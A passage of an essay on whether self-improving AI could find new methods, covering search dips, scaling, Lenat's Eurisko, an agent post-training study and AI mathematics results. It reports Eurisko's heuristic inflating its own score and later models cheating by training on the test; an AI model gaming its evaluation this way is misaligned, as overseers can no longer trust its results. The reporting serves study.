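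Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI #197* that any fixed list of what AI will do starts from a bad premise, because new capabilities keep appearing where nobody had looked for them. He is less certain about timing, and writes in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not.

This record is strong evidence against claims that AI will never do a particular task, but weaker evidence that present methods are enough, because the methods changed along the way. Scale and ordinary post-training were enough to answer the question about the table. Models solved the ARC puzzles only after developers added large-scale RL and long reasoning, which supports Chollet's view that pretraining alone would not solve them. The Riemann proof also came after that change, so it shows what the reasoning paradigm can do but not what the earlier paradigm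 could have done.

Optimists have missed their targets too. Carmakers and technology companies spent much of the 2010s promising cars that could drive themselves anywhere, and in October 2026 LeCun pointed out that no such cars existed yet.

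## Whether self-improving AI could find the new paradigm itself

The fourth premise of the case for a stall is that a loop optimising measurable targets will not find a replacement for present methods if they stop producing improvements. New methods often score worse at first because they compete with methods that researchers have tuned for years. A new method's advantage may appear only at a scale too expensive for routine tests, and its main strength may be something that no existing benchmark measures.

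### Searches that cannot cross a dip

Suppose a loop starts from a mature method that scores 70. Switching to a better method takes three changes, which bring the score to 55, then 62, then 85. A loop that keeps only immediate gains rejects the first change, because 55 is less than 70, and so never reaches 85. It can still make real gains by improving the old method, perhaps to 74.

A self-improvement loop is unlikely to find a new paradigm by luck. Suppose the paradigm requires three changes, and the loop has 100 options for each, only one of which is right. If each right change raised the score, finding all three would take about 300 attempts on average. If the score rises only once all three are in place, the loop has to guess them together, and each random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

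Some systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep lower-scoring versions and sometimes return to them. This makes it possible to get past a temporary drop in score, but the system still needs a way to identify which weak version is worth developing. After two steps there are 10,000 combinations, and nearly all of them score badly because they are poor designs rather than early versions of a good one.

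Scale can hide a better method too. Suppose the reducible losses of two methods are:

- Old method: 100 × C^(−0.15)
- New method: 150 × C^(−0.20)

C is the training compute, as a multiple of the compute used in a small test run. The old method's exponent is close to the one implied by the Chinchilla formula.

| Compute | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 3,300 | 30 | 30 |
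| 1 million | 13 | 9 |

A loop that compares the methods in one small run will discard the new one, which only catches up at about 3,300 times as much compute. But the first two rows already suggest that the new method will overtake the old one, because its loss falls by 60 per cent between them, compared with 50 per cent for the old method. Developers can fix this by changing the metric. If the loop tested each idea at several sizes and rewarded the steepest fall in loss, it would keep the new method.

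A new method is harder to evaluate when nobody knows what it will be good at. For example, a benchmark that counts correct answers after unlimited training would not measure whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job from a handful of examples.

### Eurisko

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built programs meant to go beyond the ideas they started with. The first, AM, explored elementary mathematics using *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. For example, if two concepts shared some examples but not all, AM could define their overlap as a new concept. Haase explains in *Discovery Systems* (1987) how this rule led AM to the prime numbers. AM eventually stalled, apparently because it could not devise new heuristics for the subjects it had discovered. Lenat therefore designed its successor, Eurisko, to modify its own heuristics as well.

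Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a space fleet. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with it had played the game before. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. After many simulated battles, Eurisko had settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast ships without armour.

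One of Eurisko's discoveries came from a losing design. In a simulated battle, an otherwise hopeless fleet could not be finished off because its last ship, a tiny lifeboat, was too agile to hit. A search guided only by overall results would have discarded the fleet. Eurisko also analysed why battles turned out as they did, and made a new design rule to include one such ship.

Much of what Eurisko found, however, concerned the rule book. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat called such finds loopholes and doubted that they applied much to real naval design. He also reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of running time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He credited 60 per cent of the victory to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

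The program also scored each heuristic's usefulness, up to about 1,000. One new heuristic quickly reached 999. Lenat eventually found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat put a small part of the program beyond their reach.

A self-improvement loop looking for a new paradigm may never rate a new kind of method highly if it cannot change the standards it uses to judge methods. But allowing it to change those standards creates another problem, because it may simply change them to raise its own scores.

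In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, but it devised no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown emphasised how such programs represent ideas. As Lenat had explained a year earlier, AM stored a mathematical concept as a few lines of Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. Heuristics were much longer, and small changes nearly always ruined them. Lenat made progress only after dividing them into many labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3.

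Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, identified another obstacle, which is that a discovery program has to be able to build on its own discoveries. AM arrived at numbers by treating lists of the same length as equivalent. But it used the heuristic behind this step only once. The heuristic could recognise only a few simple patterns in lists, and it could do nothing further with the concept it had produced.

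Language models have largely overcome the problem with long code because they can rewrite whole programs without breaking them. But another of Lenat's warnings still applies. He pointed out that a program experimenting inside a simulation of Newtonian physics might rediscover Newton's laws but never Einstein's. An AI company's training runs are real experiments, so they can produce results nobody anticipated. A benchmark is more like the simulation, since it rewards only what its designers thought to include.

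Most of the evidence about Eurisko comes from Lenat, who also steered it, so nobody knows what it could have done without him. Researchers could now find out, because the code turned up in Stanford's archives in 2023, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

### Agents that refine a plan but rarely replace it

Today's agents can change a whole training plan, but they seldom do. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 attempts at PostTrainBench, in which agents have ten hours to post-train a small model. The paper defined a *strategy* as a combination of training algorithm, data source and training stages. It counted everything else, such as fixing bugs, formatting data and adjusting settings, as execution.

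An agent that never leaves its first strategy can fall short for two reasons:

total shortfall = (best possible score − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − agent's score)

More tuning reduces only the second part. If the best possible score is 80, the first strategy can reach at most 65, and the agent has scored 60, perfect tuning would add 5 points and leave a gap of 15.

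The agents changed strategy in 74 of 3,557 pairs of consecutive training runs, or 2.1 per cent. Their first choice of strategy depended more on which agent was used than on the task. Claude Code usually retrained all of a model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small add-on. Even on the AIME maths competition, where scores stayed close to zero, no type of agent changed strategy in more than 11 per cent of pairs.

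Lim and colleagues then gave Claude Code a journal, a library of practical advice and a second agent to diagnose its models. With this help, it closed 75 per cent of the gap between the base model and the official post-trained version, up from 49 per cent. But in three runs the team checked in detail, it adopted all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one of these runs, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 reviews. Claude Code wrote a script for it but never ran it, and instead trained 14 variants of its original approach.

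The researchers restarted three finished runs from the middle and told the agent to switch to an alternative they named. Compared with the original runs, its final score rose from 47.8 to 65.2 per cent on school maths and from 52.0 to 62.8 per cent on coding, and it solved two of 30 AIME problems instead of none. When the researchers only asked it to reconsider, it kept its approach all three times.

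These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit of switching. Runs with the same journal, advice and second agent, but no order to switch, averaged 77.3 per cent on school maths and 62.8 per cent on coding. The order to switch therefore improved weak runs, but not beyond this average. The researchers also chose when to switch, and what to switch to, after seeing how the original runs had ended.

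Staying with a plan can also be sensible. The agents averaged fewer than four training runs per attempt, which left little room to test an alternative properly. When they did change algorithms, the results were mixed. One change raised a model's win rate at writing from about 8 to 16.7 per cent, while another lowered a quality score from 0.539 to 0.478. It is also hard to tell whether slow progress is temporary or a sign of a dead end. Lenat deliberately made Eurisko stay with a subject when progress slowed, because a researcher who leaves at the first lull makes only superficial discoveries.

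The agents in this study were choosing among methods that people had already invented, and inventing one is harder. But developers can work around the weakness by running several strategies in parallel. Lim and colleagues suggest making agents decide explicitly after each evaluation whether to continue or switch, and training them on pairs of runs, one that continued and one that switched. Turing Post describes another proposal, Metaⁿ, which adds layers above an agent to study its failures and advise it on strategy.

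Newer models may behave differently. The detailed experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, which was several versions behind Anthropic's best model by the end of 2026. Lim and colleagues had tried later models, including Claude Fable 5, but set them aside because their results varied widely or they cheated, for example by training on the test.

### Architectures and learning rules that AI has found

AI has found new designs when people set up the search. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu and colleagues had agents propose, program and test new network designs. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, they reported 106 designs that improved on human ones. All of these used *linear attention*, an alternative to the Transformer's central mechanism that needs less computation and that people had already invented. The tests used small models, so they don't show whether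 any of the designs has a better exponent or a higher ceiling, the marks of a new paradigm.

Some agents now work on the training process. Lim and colleagues cite several 2026 systems that search for better data, settings or training strategies, and report that each improved on hand-designed versions.

Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more striking result in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). They used the experience of many game-playing agents to improve the agents' learning rule. The final rule beat every existing one on Atari, a standard set of video games. It also outperformed several leading methods on tests that weren't used to develop it.

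This shows that a loop optimising a score can discover a better learning rule than any that people have designed. But small changes to the rule measurably affected how well the agents played, so the search could improve it gradually without first making it much worse. A search for a new paradigm may lack this advantage. People had also decided what information the rule could use and which parts of learning it could control.

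### How original AI's mathematics is

Mathematical work from autumn 2026 gives another reason to doubt that AI can only refine existing methods. In September, OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite. *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI put thousands of agents on the question and that they found the proof in 88 hours.

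The original idea seems to have come from people. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, summarises a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who credits the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had studied how blow-up can arise when an outside force acts on a fluid. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge extended the approach to several related equations, with considerable help from Claude and Codex.

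Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies all the allegations, as Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that there is no proof OpenAI trained its model on the pair's private work, although the company at first could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

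If Buckmaster is right about the origins of the method, AI did not start this research programme but took it much further than people had, which is a major achievement. OpenAI's paper lists the company as its only author, so readers cannot tell which steps came from the agents and which from staff. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that blow-up can happen without any outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

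OpenAI's models have settled other famous problems. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the company published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) describes how an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

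Experts had failed to solve these problems for decades, so routine use of known techniques was presumably not enough. But a long and unlikely combination of those techniques might have been enough, and thousands of agents can try far more combinations than people can.

Recent work on elliptic curves is a clearer case of persistence. The *rank* of such a curve measures how rich its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

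These records fit Epoch AI's finding that models doing research tend to reuse existing ideas. But a new paradigm can build on existing ideas. The Transformer, for example, was built around attention, a mechanism that researchers had already used alongside older network designs. A system that recombines existing ideas on a huge scale could therefore come across a new paradigm, if it could recognise one.

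### Why a paradigm is harder to check than a proof

Recognising a new paradigm is much harder than recognising a proof. Agents working on a conjecture have an exact statement to prove, and a proof checker can verify their proof before anyone uses it. Nobody can say in advance what a new paradigm must look like, and its value may become clear only after years of development.

In the earlier example of two methods, a company with enough compute for a million small tests could take only about 300 ideas to the scale at which the new method drew level with the old one. It could instead test about 9,000 ideas at 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest size and compare how fast the losses fell, but a steep early fall might not last. More agents would produce more ideas without reducing the compute needed for each test.

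Human researchers also have to decide which unfinished ideas deserve more compute, and they often choose badly. The fourth premise therefore requires both that paradigms are hard to find and that AI remains so much worse than people at judging early ideas that its greater speed can't make up for it. Today's agents appear to be worse, but there is little evidence about how quickly their judgement is improving.

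A self-improvement loop might also find a broad advance while pursuing a narrow target. One such advance would be the algorithm in Cunningham and colleagues' scenario that learns from far fewer examples. Developers would have reason to seek one even with a loop limited to AI research, because good training data are scarce. They could set a target as simple as reaching the same loss with half the text.

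Narrow work has sometimes had wider uses, though the precedents are modest. They include the Muon optimizer, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered.

A method that halves the text needed on one dataset might still work only on that dataset. Developers would have to test it on an unfamiliar subject and in a larger model. If it also needed far fewer examples in those tests, a narrow search would have produced the kind of learner that Sutskever thinks current methods don't produce.
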